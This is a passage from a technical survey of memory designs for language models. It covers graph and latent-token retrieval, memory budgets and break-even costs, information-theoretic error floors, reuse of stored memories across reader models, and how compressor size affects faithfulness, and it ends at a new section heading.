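*FuseRAG* (Wang, Li and Cai, 2026) tests more clearly what vectors and words each contribute. The system finds connected passages in a graph and encodes each of their tokens as a vector. It adds one vector per passage to carry information from neighbouring passages, and feeds the result into some of the model's layers as keys and values. The prompt contains only the question and a few facts in words, with a limit of 32, 64 or 128 tokens.

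On MuSiQue, with Llama 3 8B and a limit of 64 tokens of plain text, the full system's F1 was 30.4. It fell to 23.1 without the facts written as text and to 22.6 without the vectors. Removing only the exchange of information between passages lowered it to 26.5, so the graph does more than help find passages. Raising the limit to 128 tokens increased F1 to 41.1. Wang and colleagues also train some weights in the reader, so these results may not hold for a strictly frozen one.

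Mixing readable facts with vectors makes inspection harder. A person can read the facts in FuseRAG's prompt, but the model also receives whole passages as vectors. If the date of *Life in the Freezer* isn't among the readable facts, the model may still have received it. Changing a date in the prompt isn't a clean test, because the original may remain in the vectors. In Knowledge Capsules, a person who corrects a date in a stored triple must also recompute the triple's vectors, or the reader will keep receiving the old date. LatentGraphMem gives its reader only the question and the list of facts as text.

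## How accuracy depends on the memory budget

Most papers measure a memory by the number of tokens it gives the reader, which is how Memorilla comes to have a compression ratio of 4,212 on NarrativeQA. That number leaves out the cost of building and storing the memory, and the time people spend waiting for it. A design can be the cheapest on one of these measures and the most expensive on another, so it helps to keep four budgets apart:

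- The reader budget, as before, counts memory tokens per question.
- The writing budget is the computation that turns the document into a store, which the owner pays for once per document.
- The storage budget is the number of bytes the store takes up between questions.
- The delay is the time a user waits for the store to be ready, and then for each answer.

Colaco and Lahjouji propose comparing methods by the bytes of memory they retain per token of original text. This allows a trimmed key-value cache to be compared directly with a written summary, but it can't replace the other measures, and their proposed benchmark also reports speed and price.

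### One document, five memories

In this example, a reader like Qwen3-8B, whose input vectors have 4,096 numbers, answers from a document of 100,000 tokens. Plain retrieval sends it five passages of 256 tokens, and a graph memory sends 30 triples of about 15 tokens. One set of latent tokens replaces the whole document at 16 times compression, and a question-conditioned memory like Memorilla sends 16 vectors.

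| Memory | Reader tokens per question | Reader's cache for those tokens | What processes the document beforehand | Size of the store |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full text | 100,000 | 14.7 GB | Nothing | 0.4 MB |
| Five passages | 1,280 | 189 MB | An embedding model | 2.4 MB |
| 30 triples | 450 | 66 MB | A language model, which also writes out the facts | 0.2 MB |
| Latent tokens, 16 times compression | 6,250 | 922 MB | Two layers copied from the reader | 51 MB |
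| Question-conditioned latent tokens | 16 | 2.4 MB | An embedding model | 2.0 MB |

The cache sizes are based on Fallahpour and colleagues' figure for Qwen3-8B, about 147 kilobytes per token. The store sizes assume four bytes of text per token, two bytes per number in a vector, embeddings of 2,560 numbers, and 32 triples for every 1,024-token chunk. A graph that also stores a vector for each triple would be larger.

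The latent tokens take 6,250 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 51 MB, which is 128 times the size of the text they replace. They compress the text in tokens but not in bytes, since each vector takes 8,192 bytes and replaces 16 tokens that would take about 64 bytes as text. Each vector would have to replace more than 2,048 tokens for the latent tokens to take less storage than the text. They do save memory on the chip, where the reader's cache shrinks from 14.7 GB to 0.9 GB.

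The reader budget for latent-token memory also grows with the document, because the compression ratio is fixed. At 16 times compression, the latent tokens outnumber the tokens in five passages once the document is longer than 20,480 tokens.

Cutting the reader budget also eventually stops saving time, because the reader still has to write its answer. At the speeds Fallahpour and colleagues measured for short and long inputs, the five passages would add between 0.05 and 0.2 seconds.

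### When the writing pays for itself

If W is the cost of writing the memory and R is the cost of reading it for one question, the total cost after n questions is

cost = W + nR

W is close to zero for plain retrieval because embedding models need so little compute. To build a graph, a language model must read all 100,000 tokens once, but each question then takes 450 tokens instead of 1,280, a saving of 830. If all tokens count equally, these savings offset the initial reading after 100,000/830, or about 120, questions.

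This calculation ignores the tokens that the language model writes while it builds the graph, which Xiao and colleagues call the most critical factor in construction. At 32 triples per chunk, the model would write about 54,000 tokens. If output costs five times as much as input, W rises to the equivalent of 369,000 input tokens, and the graph breaks even after about 440 questions. If a cheaper model extracts the triples at a tenth of the reader model's prices, 44 questions are enough.

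The calculation also assumes that 30 triples are as useful as five passages, and in most tests they aren't. A graph system that also sends the source text, as EffiRAG does at about three times the cost of plain retrieval, may never save reader tokens, so it is worth using only if its answers are better.

At Claude Fable 5.2's rate of $8 per million input tokens, a thousand questions cost $800 with the full text, about $10 with five passages and about $4 with the triples, including reading the document but not the output. If the questions arrive in quick succession, the provider can reuse its cache of the document at $0.20 per million tokens, which cuts the cost of the full text to about $21. For a single document, a difference of a few points in accuracy should usually matter more than the money saved by sending 450 tokens instead of 1,280.

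Building a graph can also mean a long wait. Zhao and colleagues timed five systems on NovelQA, a set of questions about novels, with Qwen2.5-7B doing all the language-model work. Their own system, which they present in *E^2GraphRAG* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), uses ordinary language software to pick out names and nouns, and links any two that share a sentence. It needs a language model only to write a tree of summaries. The table gives the time to index one novel and the accuracy (%) on NovelQA and a second test, InfiniteChoice:

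| System | Time to index a novel | NovelQA | InfiniteChoice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GraphRAG, local search | 3.8 hours | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 3.1 hours | 44.6 | 48.9 |
| LightRAG | 1.5 hours | 38.6 | 45.4 |
| RAPTOR | 47 minutes | 37.3 | 34.9 |
| The system of Zhao and colleagues | 23 minutes | 45.6 | 43.2 |

A writing time ten times the shortest gave no gain on the first test and a gain of three to six points on the second. The ranking also depends on the model. With Llama 3.1 8B, HippoRAG 2 took four hours per novel and its accuracy on NovelQA fell to 26.0%. The comparison doesn't include a plain retrieval system, so we can't tell whether even the 23 minutes are worthwhile.

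Within one design, a smaller writing budget seems to lower answer quality. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had EffiRAG extract facts from all 68 chunks in their test, then from only 45, 24, 4 and 1. Answer quality, as judged by a language model, fell as the number of chunks went down.

### A floor on the error rate

Information theory limits how well any memory of a given size can perform. Colaco and Lahjouji use Fano's inequality to derive this limit for all the methods they survey. Let Y be the correct answer, Q the question, A the reader's answer, and K the number of possible answers. Suppose the memory holds at most B bits, let P be the probability that A is wrong, and take logarithms to base 2.

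The entropy H(Y | Q) is the number of bits of uncertainty about the answer for someone who knows the question but hasn't read the document. The reader learns about the document only through the memory, so its answer can remove at most B of those bits:

H(Y | Q, A) ≥ H(Y | Q) − B

The uncertainty that remains also has an upper limit. Someone who knows A could identify the correct answer by first learning whether A is right, which takes at most one bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability P, naming the correct answer takes at most log K more bits:

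H(Y | Q, A) ≤ 1 + P log K

Putting the two together gives

P ≥ (H(Y | Q) − B − 1) / log K

Suppose a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, so identifying the correct one takes 10 bits. If the memory holds 4 bits, the reader is wrong at least half of the time, since (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 1/2.

Fano's inequality gives a correct but weak limit for a single question. The true error rate in this example is much higher, because four bits can distinguish only 16 cases. The reader is therefore right at most 16 times in 1,024, and wrong at least 98.4% of the time.

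It is much closer to the truth for a memory that covers many facts. *The Cost of Compression* (*The Cost of Compression*, 2026) uses a standard result for independent facts with K equally likely values each. If a share D of the facts may come out wrong, the memory needs at least this many bits per fact:

R(D) = log K − h(D) − D log(K − 1)

Here h(D) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability D. With K = 1,024 and D = 0.5, the formula gives almost exactly 4 bits per fact. A memory of 4,000 bits is therefore enough to get about half of 1,000 facts right, which matches the lower bound on error from Fano's inequality.

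The simplest way to use 4,000 bits is to store 400 of the facts in full and guess the others, which gets about 60% wrong. The better code gets 50% wrong because the writer can choose which half comes out right, which saves nearly one bit per fact. However, the reader can't tell which answers are right, so if a wrong answer does more harm than "I don't know", storing 400 facts in full may be better.

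The same inequality limits how well a system can search. *Toward a Theory of Hierarchical Memory for Language Agents* (2026) applies it to a memory with several levels, where the system uses a summary of each group to decide which one to open. If the summaries provide only 4 bits of information about where the evidence is, the system can choose among at most about 47 groups and still be right 90% of the time.

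### What it costs not to know the question

A memory written before the question is known has to serve every question somebody might ask. Colaco and Lahjouji put the penalty for this at H(Q) bits, which is far too small for a document of 1,000 or more yes-or-no facts.

Suppose the document contains 1,000 independent facts of 10 bits each and the question asks for one at random, so H(Q) is about 10 bits. A memory written after the question needs only the 10 bits of the answer. The formula gives 20 bits for a memory written before the question, but that memory has to hold all 10,000 bits to answer every question correctly. With only 20 bits, about 99% of the answers would be wrong.

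The mistake is to treat the whole memory as if it were about the fact in question. A memory of B bits can hold, on average, only B/1,000 bits about each of 1,000 independent facts, so the floor for a memory written in advance is

P ≥ (10 − B/1,000 − 1) / 10

At B = 4,000, this gives the same one-half as before. The original version gives a negative number, which rules out nothing.

The H(Q) penalty can't come from the original inequality either. That inequality holds equally for memories written before and after the question, so it can't measure the difference between them. H(Q) is the number of bits it would take to tell the writer the question, and the reader doesn't need to get those bits from the memory. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) leaves the question out of the memory budget because the model sees it directly when it answers. It is sounder to calculate separate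 limits for memories written before and after the question. *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026) credits an earlier study of prompt compression with doing this.

A term like H(Q) does appear if the store has to label its facts. Labelling one fact among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so labelling all of them would increase the store from 10,000 bits to 20,000. The main theorem in *The Cost of Compression* omits labels, which favours the memory. Real graphs have to store them, because the subject and relation of a triple are the label and only the object is the answer.

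Questions are rarely spread evenly across facts, which makes a memory written in advance more useful. If 80% of the questions were about the same 50 facts, a 500-bit memory of those facts would be enough to answer them.

### Two small experiments on the theory

Colaco and Lahjouji also tested their theory with Qwen2.5-1.5B on one consumer graphics card. In the first experiment, they hid a key and its value in 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and asked the model for the value. They shrank the model's key-value cache in six ways, including deleting entries at random, and tested each method at five budgets. The model always answered correctly with the full cache, but accuracy was at or near zero for every method below about a quarter of the full budget.

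This collapse probably happened because the methods discarded the hidden fact, since they mostly choose what to keep without knowing the question. The paper takes it as confirmation of the Fano bound, but the memory was many times larger than the answer needed. Even a quarter of the smallest cache holds the keys and values of about 500 tokens, and the answer takes only a few.

In the second experiment, the model read a long document in pieces and had to remember 12 facts. One version repeatedly replaced its notes with a new summary. It recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, and did worst when it summarised most often. The other version kept all the original pieces and retrieved the relevant one when asked a question. It recalled about 95% of the facts, however often the compaction step ran.

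The survey describes this as a comparison at the same average budget, but that mixes two of the four budgets. The version that kept everything may have given the reader no more tokens, but its store grew with the document while the summary stayed small. The experiment supports keeping the original text, which takes only 0.4 MB for 100,000 tokens. It doesn't show that one kind of memory makes better use of the same number of bytes.

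### How much one vector can hold

At 16 bits per number, 16 vectors of 4,096 numbers nominally hold 1,048,576 bits, about a hundred times what the 1,000 facts need. The theoretical minimum size therefore doesn't explain why latent tokens lose names and dates. The practical limits are how much a writer can encode in the vectors and how much a frozen reader can extract from them.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured the second limit by dispensing with a general writer. They put one trainable vector in front of a frozen model and adjusted it until the model could reproduce a particular text from it, then started again with a new vector for the next text. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

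| Type of text | Longest text that fits in one vector | Information supplied by the vector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Books | 1,568 tokens | 4,866 bits |
| Fan fiction published after the model's release | 1,568 tokens | 4,769 bits |
| Random words | 792 tokens | 4,541 bits |

The last column shows how many fewer bits the model needs to reproduce the text once it has the vector. This number is nearly the same for all three, so a vector has a roughly fixed capacity in bits, about 7% of the nominal 65,536. More tokens fit when the model can already guess some of them.

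Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B could reproduce 512 tokens from one vector and 7,168 from 16. Kuratov and colleagues estimate that 128 vectors would let Llama 3.1 8B reproduce *The Hobbit*, about 120,000 tokens. Three vectors would hold the 1,000 facts of 10 bits each. Even at 1,568 tokens per vector, the vectors take up more bytes than the text.

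Memory writers that must handle any text in one pass fall far short of this. Kuratov and colleagues put the limit of existing methods at about 10 tokens per vector for lossless compression. Xu and colleagues report that, with Qwen2.5-7B, LatentPress at 16 tokens per vector has an F1 of 37.8, against 43.8 for the full text.

A single vector holds slightly fewer tokens than the reported 1,568. Kuratov and colleagues counted a text as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens while being shown the correct text up to each point. In *Progressive Cramming* (2026), Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues let the model continue from its own output instead, and average accuracy on the 1,568-token texts fell from 99.96% to 40%, with a standard deviation of 49 points. The remaining errors tend to fall on the first or second token, and one early mistake spoils everything after it. When they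 added the text one token at a time and required every token to be right, a single vector still held 1,438 tokens on average.

Their other results help explain why a general writer has trouble reaching it. With SmolLM2 1.7B, they looked for a set of 256 directions in vector space that would work for many texts. Such a set held 742 tokens per vector for the 50 texts used to find it, but only 9 for new texts. Equally good vectors for the same text can also lie far apart. A one-pass writer therefore has no simple common pattern to learn, at least for exact reproduction.

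A vector that lets a model recite a text may be useless for anything else. Tarasov and colleagues added crammed vectors to the prompts of two multiple-choice tests and kept the original text. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. Guessing would score 25%. On a test in which the model had to write its answers, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm.

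Preventing the model from attending to the vector in its first several layers brought accuracy back to normal but destroyed the model's ability to recite the text, so the same early layers are responsible for both the recitation and the loss of accuracy. Cartridges and the models of Li and colleagues had the same problem when trained only to reproduce text.

A larger reader budget helps a question-answering memory only if the writer can fill it with useful information. Training Memorilla with 128 tokens instead of 16 brought no consistent gain. When the system trained with 16 tokens was limited to its first four, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell from 44.6% to 26.6%, barely above the 25.6% that the reader gets with no documents. The module had learned to spread its information over all 16 tokens, so this drop doesn't show that the task needs that many.

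The reader's size also limits how much it can recover from a vector. Tarasov and colleagues cut Qwen3-8B to its first few layers, briefly retrained each version, and measured how many tokens it could reproduce from one vector. The average was 119 with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 for the full 36-layer model. Larger models generally held more at the same depth. But Llama 3.1 8B holds nearly twice as much as Qwen3-8B with vectors of the same length, so vector length doesn't determine how much a given reader can recover.

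## Whether a memory built with one model works with another

Some models recover much more from a stored vector than others do, so its usefulness depends on the model that reads it. This is a problem when a memory has to outlast the model. A law firm, for example, may keep an archive of contracts for decades, while developers replace their language models every few months. If the memory works only with the old model, the firm has to rebuild it at every upgrade or keep running that model.

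### What a new reader can reuse

"Transfer" can mean any of three things, and their costs differ a lot:

- Reusing the store means giving the new reader the passages, triples or vectors written for the old one.
- Reusing the trained module means keeping the component that writes or searches the memory and running it for the new reader without further training.
- Retraining a projection means keeping the stored vectors and training only the small network that converts them to the new reader's input size.

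The new reader can also differ from the old one in size, in version or in family (Llama instead of Qwen, for example). This is what each design allows, judging by how it works:

| Design | What the new reader can reuse | What needs new training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passage retrieval | The text and its embeddings | Nothing |
| LatentGraphMem | The triples, their vectors and both small models | Nothing |
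| xRAG | The passage embeddings | The projection |
| Memorilla | The chunk embeddings | The projection, and perhaps the attention layers |
| LatentPress | The original text, if someone kept it | The adapter |
| Cartridges | The original text and the made-up questions | The cache for every document |
| MemGen | Nothing | Both sets of added weights |

xRAG is the clearest case for retraining only a projection, because a general search model makes its embeddings without reference to any reader. Memorilla's embeddings are just as general. But its slots and attention layers learned from errors that passed back through Qwen3-8B, and no published test shows whether a new projection alone would adapt them to another reader.

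LatentPress needs a new adapter for each reader because the adapter works on that reader's embeddings. The adapter is a 3,584 by 3,584 matrix for Qwen2.5-7B and a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix for Qwen2.5-14B. Training the adapter and writing the memory are both quick, so upgrading to a new reader takes little time for an owner who has its weights and still has the text.

### Why text passes between models and vectors don't

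A stored passage is plain text, so it doesn't depend on the model that reads it. Each model splits the text into its own tokens and looks up its own embedding for each one. A latent token is a list of numbers that enters the model without this lookup, and it is usable only by the model it was made for.

Even two models that behave identically can fail to share latent tokens. Suppose a model multiplies each input embedding x by a weight matrix W. Choose any rotation matrix R, and build a second model whose embeddings are Rx and whose weights are WR⁻¹. For ordinary text,

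(WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx

so the rotation cancels out. (A real model would need the same adjustment in every layer.) The two models now give the same answer to every prompt. But if someone takes a latent token m written for the first model and inserts it into the second, the result is

(WR⁻¹)m = W(R⁻¹m)

Suppose a second model is identical to the first except that its internal vectors are rotated by R. It treats a latent token m built with the first model as the first would treat R⁻¹m. For example, if the vectors have two entries and R is a counterclockwise quarter turn, the token (1, 0) has the effect in the second model that (0, −1) has in the first. Separately trained models differ by much more than a rotation, and their vectors often have different numbers of entries.

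Access to the reader is the other obstacle. Training a latent memory usually requires the reader's weights, and sometimes also its output probabilities. Using the memory afterwards usually requires software that accepts vectors. Commercial interfaces generally don't offer these, so only the maker of a closed model could add a latent memory to it. Quek, Lee and colleagues (2026) call a memory's dependence on one model "representation coupling" in *MEMO*.

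The text doesn't have to be readable by people, though. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, prompted large models to rewrite documents as a dense mixture of abbreviations, symbols, emoji and words from several languages. The writers didn't see the questions, and none of the models had any training for the task. The table gives accuracy (%) on 214 questions from QuALITY:

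| Reader | Original text | Written by GPT-5.4 | Written by Claude | Written by Gemini | Written by DeepSeek | Written by Qwen | Written by Kimi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 94.4 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 83.2 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| Gemini | 97.2 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 88.3 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT | 94.4 | 92.5 | 90.7 | 83.2 | 82.7 | 75.7 | 70.6 |

Models don't seem to work best with memories they wrote themselves. Gemini and DeepSeek each answered more questions correctly from GPT-5.4's text than from their own. Which model writes the memory matters more than whether the same model reads it. GPT-5.4's advantage comes partly from compressing less. On another test, it removed about 75% of the text, while Gemini removed more than 95%.

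### One graph builder with three readers

LatentGraphMem searches its triples as vectors but hands the selected ones over as words, so changing the reader should be easy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained its two modules, each with 1.5 billion weights, once and used them unchanged with three frozen readers. The first three columns of figures are averages over HotpotQA, NarrativeQA and WikiHop, in percent, and the last three are the gains over the full text on each test:

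| Reader | Full text | LatentGraphMem | Gain | HotpotQA | NarrativeQA | WikiHop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.11 | 56.08 | 3.97 | 6.40 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 50.70 | 58.64 | 7.94 | 11.80 | 6.50 | 5.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.74 | 63.34 | 8.60 | 17.60 | 0.00 | 8.19 |

The modules remained useful with reader models they weren't built around. The memory did at least as well as the full text on every test, though with Qwen3-8B it did no better on NarrativeQA.

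Whether the gain grows with the size of the reader, as the averages suggest, is less clear. SmolLM3 comes from a different family, and Qwen3 is a later generation than Qwen2.5, so the readers differ in more than size. On HotpotQA, accuracy with the full text fell from 80.2% to 77.1% to 72.6% as the readers got larger, while accuracy with LatentGraphMem rose from 86.6% to 90.2%. About two-thirds of the growth in the gain therefore comes from the full-text baseline getting worse. A larger model shouldn't find 1,310 tokens harder to read, so the cause may be how the larger readers phrase their answers.

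Nor can the table show whether reuse loses any accuracy, because Zhang, Yang and colleagues didn't train modules specially for the larger readers.

They contrast their system with MemGen, which they say requires a memory module and a reader trained at comparable scales. They don't support this with an experiment, but the design of MemGen implies an even stricter limit. Zhang, Fu and Yan build both of its components, the trigger and the weaver, as LoRA adapters on the reader itself. An adapter of this kind adds a small correction to an existing weight matrix:

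W' = W + BA

Here B and A are narrow matrices whose outer dimensions must match those of W. Qwen2.5-1.5B uses internal vectors of 1,536 numbers and Qwen3-8B uses 4,096, so an adapter trained on one can't attach to the other. It would fit another model with matrices of the same shape, but it would be adjusting weights it wasn't trained with. MemGen's memory module is a modified copy of the reader, so there is no separate module whose scale could be "comparable".

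MemGen stores everything it has learned in these added weights, so switching to a new reader model means repeating the whole training, and the owner must have kept the training examples.

### Latent tokens read by a newer version

The most direct test of reusing stored vectors comes from Zheng and colleagues. They trained their one-token-per-item memory with Llama 3 8B as the reader, then gave the same tokens to Llama 3.1 8B with no further training. These are average F1 scores over HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue:

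| What the reader received | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five items, one latent token each | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Five items, eight latent tokens each | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| Five sentences found by keyword search | 35.9 | 35.5 |
| The full text | 38.0 | 48.4 |

The latent tokens worked about as well with the newer reader as with the old one. With one token per item, switching to the newer reader changed F1 from 48.9 to 48.3 on HotpotQA, from 36.7 to 39.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 19.2 to 18.4 on MuSiQue.

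Llama 3.1 scores ten points higher than the older model when reading the full text, but almost none of that improvement appeared when it used the memory. With eight tokens per item, the older model scored three points higher with the memory than with the full text, while Llama 3.1 scored nearly seven points lower. Sentences found by keyword search gave the newer model no advantage either, so the problem isn't specific to vectors. A better model probably gains little when it has only five short items to read.

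Zheng and colleagues also report that the eight-token version beats the strongest text search with the new reader, but that comparison isn't reliable. The scores listed for that search, which uses a Qwen3 embedding model, are almost identical to those for the old reader, whereas the scores for the other searches changed. The team seems to have reused the old figures.

This is close to the easiest case of transfer, because the two readers have the same maker, size and vector length, and successive versions of a model may share much of their training. For Mistral 7B, which is from a different family, Zheng and colleagues trained the system with that reader instead of reusing the tokens. Training takes about 20 hours on the text tests.

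With training, a writer and a reader from different model families can work together. With Llama 3 8B as the reader, a Qwen compressor with 1.5 billion weights reached an average F1 of 32.3, compared with 34.9 for the one-billion-weight Llama compressor. The network that connects the compressor to the reader has only about 19 million weights. Retraining just that network for a new reader would be an obvious experiment, but the paper doesn't include it.

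### Handing over a half-read document

A reader's internal state is tied even more closely to one model than a latent token is. In *LatentPort*, Villani (2026) tested whether a larger model could still take over a smaller model's state partway through a document.

The two models, Qwen3.5 4B and 9B, are hybrids. Eight of their 32 layers use ordinary attention, with a key-value cache that grows with the text. The other 24 are recurrent layers, which keep a matrix S of fixed size and update it at every token:

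S' = α S(t−1)

S(t) = S' + β (v − S'k) kᵀ

Here k and v are the current token's key and value, and α and β are computed by the model as it reads. The layer first fades the old contents, then looks up k in the matrix and writes in the difference between the result and v. If β is 1 and k has length 1, looking up k afterwards returns exactly v.

The 4B model's internal vectors have 2,560 numbers and the 9B model's have 4,096, but their recurrent matrices have the same shape. This lets Villani's system copy the matrices directly between the models. It translates the attention cache with fitted linear maps.

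In the main test, the 4B model read 4,096 tokens of a web document. The 9B model then received the state without reading those tokens, and predicted the next 64. The score is the average negative log-probability of the correct token, over 64 documents, so lower is better:

| Model and state | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| 9B after reading the text itself | 1.913 |
| 9B with the 4B model's state, plus a small trained correction | 1.989 |
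| 9B with the 4B model's state, no correction | 2.018 |
| 4B continuing by itself | 2.042 |
| 9B with no state | 2.842 |
| 9B with the corrected state from a different document | 3.178 |

Using a memory the 4B model had built from the text, the 9B model got 91.8% of the benefit of reading the text itself. It also predicted better than the 4B model, but only by about two-fifths of the gap between the two models.

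Most of the useful information was in the recurrent state. In an earlier experiment on 64 books, the translated attention cache alone barely helped, but adding the recurrent state lowered the loss by 0.747, and the loss fell for every book.

Copying the recurrent matrices also worked better than translating them with the fitted maps, even though the translated matrices were closer to the 9B model's own state on a numerical measure. The two models may share something like a common coordinate system, perhaps because they come from the same family. A close numerical match evidently doesn't guarantee a usable state, so a translator trained to produce one may still work poorly.

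The result missed all three thresholds that Villani had set in advance for calling it near-native. The loss had to be within 0.05 of the 9B model's own, but was 0.076 above it. The share of the benefit recovered had to reach 95%, and it fell short. The model also had to agree with the native 9B on the most likely next token at least 90% of the time, but agreed only 86.4% of the time. The planned test with 16,000 tokens didn't go ahead.

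The experiment covered one pair of models in one direction. The model saw the correct text at every step instead of writing its own, and it wasn't asked any questions. A model can predict the next words of a web page well from its topic and style, so the results don't show whether the 9B model could recall when *Walking with Cavemen* came out.

### Keeping the knowledge in a second model

Quek and colleagues avoid the problem of sharing vectors by having two models exchange text. Their system, MeMo, trains a memory model on the documents and leaves the reader frozen. The reader sends the memory model questions in ordinary language and uses the replies to answer the user. MeMo doesn't need the reader's weights or output probabilities, so the reader can be a closed commercial model.

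Qwen2.5-32B writes the training questions and answers from the documents. It extracts stated and implied facts, combines related ones, and rewrites any question that makes no sense without the source, such as "What did they propose?" It also writes questions that describe something and ask for its name, because a model trained on "A is B" often can't name A when given B. Other questions join facts from several documents.

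To find where the composer of *Walking with Cavemen* was born, the reader model would query the memory model for the composer's name and then for that person's birthplace. This resembles repeated search, except that a model's weights replace the index.

Quek and colleagues trained one memory model with 14 billion weights for each test and used it with two readers, Qwen2.5-32B and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. BrowseComp-Plus is a test of research questions that draw on many documents. The accuracies are in percent:

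| Test | Reader | Vector search (NV-Embed-v2) | HippoRAG 2 | MeMo | Only the relevant documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.7 | 56.1 | 54.2 | 79.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Gemini 3 Flash | 57.0 | 66.3 | 66.7 | 88.3 |
| NarrativeQA | Qwen2.5-32B | 20.6 | 21.4 | 26.9 | 51.4 |
| NarrativeQA | Gemini 3 Flash | 26.6 | 23.2 | 53.6 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen2.5-32B | 37.5 | 42.2 | 48.3 | 62.8 |
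| MuSiQue | Gemini 3 Flash | 46.6 | 57.0 | 60.2 | 73.0 |

MeMo's memory gave better answers with Gemini, the stronger reader, on all three tests. Improvement alone doesn't distinguish MeMo, since HippoRAG 2 also gained 10 points on BrowseComp-Plus and 15 on MuSiQue when the reader changed. On NarrativeQA, however, MeMo's accuracy doubled and came within seven points of what Gemini achieved with only the relevant documents in its prompt, while HippoRAG 2 gained less than two points. Gemini may be better than the weaker reader at asking the memory model useful questions about a long story.

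MeMo's memory does not depend on the reader model, but building it takes a lot of computation. For the ten books and scripts in the NarrativeQA test, MeMo generated about 1.3 million questions and answers. Fine-tuning on them took around 48 hours on eight H100 chips, or 384 chip-hours. That is about a hundred times what Cartridges need for a document collection, though with a smaller model.

Adding documents requires more training. To reduce it, Quek and colleagues trained separate memory models on two halves of the NarrativeQA documents and merged their weights, but accuracy fell from 26.9% to 15.8% with Qwen and from 53.6% to 34.5% with Gemini. In their results, the merged model still beats every retrieval system they tested with Gemini, but with Qwen it loses to vector search and HippoRAG 2, which both score above 20%. They nonetheless write that it beats every retrieval system they tested.

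The memory model also can't cite a source. If it answers that *Life in the Freezer* came out in 1995, neither the reader nor the user has a passage to check this against.

### Larger compressors can be less faithful

Anyone who trains a new compressor for a new reader also has to choose its size. *When Less is More* (2026) reports that a larger compressor can preserve the source less faithfully. The experiment used five Qwen3 models and four Llama 3.2 models, with 0.6 billion to 90 billion weights. Each was trained to compress web text by factors of 4, 16 and 64, giving 27 compressors. A fixed Llama decoder with eight billion weights then rebuilt the text from the compressors' vectors.

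The tests look for two kinds of damage, called knowledge overwriting and semantic drift. To test for knowledge overwriting, the source includes a deliberately false statement, such as that Einstein was born in France, and a question checks whether the false version survives. A compressor fails if what it learned in training overwrites the source and the answer becomes Germany. The test for semantic drift checks whether the text's relations, such as who did what to whom, are preserved. For example, "The doctor called the nurse" may come back as "The nurse called the doctor".

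The table gives the results at 16 times compression. BLEU measures how many short word sequences the rebuilt text shares with the original, and all three columns run from 0 to 1:

| Compressor | BLEU | False facts preserved | Relations preserved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
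| Qwen3 32B | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

BLEU, the usual measure, shows no problem with the largest models, but they lose many more of the facts and relations. The best compressors have about 3 to 4 billion weights. Their lead over smaller ones is tiny at 4 and 16 times compression and clear only at 64 times, where Qwen3 4B preserves 62% of the false facts and Qwen3 0.6B preserves 52%. The evidence against very large compressors is therefore much stronger than the evidence for an ideal size. The Llama results are also harder to interpret, because the 11B and 90B models were designed to take in images and so differ from the smaller two in more than size.

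The decoder doesn't seem to be why the 8B compressor did worse than the 4B one, since it also did worse with 0.6B and 4B Qwen3 decoders. A 32B compressor paired with a 32B decoder did worse than the 4B compressor too.

One proposed explanation concerns how widely the memory vectors spread. The researchers measure this with the effective rank:

r = exp(−Σ p(i) log p(i)), where p(i) = σ(i) / Σ σ(j)

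Each σ(i) is the strength of the vectors along one independent direction. If four directions are equally strong, the effective rank r is 4, and if one dominates, r is close to 1. Larger compressors had higher effective ranks, and a high rank late in training was associated with lower accuracy on the false facts. Spreading the vectors over many directions may leave likely alternatives close to the right answer, so that the model describes a white strawberry in the source as red. Removing the weakest directions improved faithfulness somewhat, though removing too many made it worse. The improvement is better evidence that rank affects faithfulness than the correlation alone.

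The effect also appears in ordinary question answering. On MuSiQue, the reader's F1 was 33.3 with the original text. With text rebuilt after fourfold compression, it was 24.1 for the 0.6B compressor, 20.8 for the 4B and 14.6 for the 32B. Here the smallest compressor was best, not the 4B one.

Other systems have benefited from a larger writer, at least up to a point. Zheng and colleagues raised their average F1 from 34.9 to 35.6 by replacing a compressor of one billion weights with one of three billion. Quek and colleagues found that a MeMo memory model with 14 billion weights beat one with 1.5 billion on all three tests and with both readers. But MeMo stores the documents in the model's weights instead of compressing each one into a few vectors, so a larger model has more room for them.

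## Whether the published comparisons are fair

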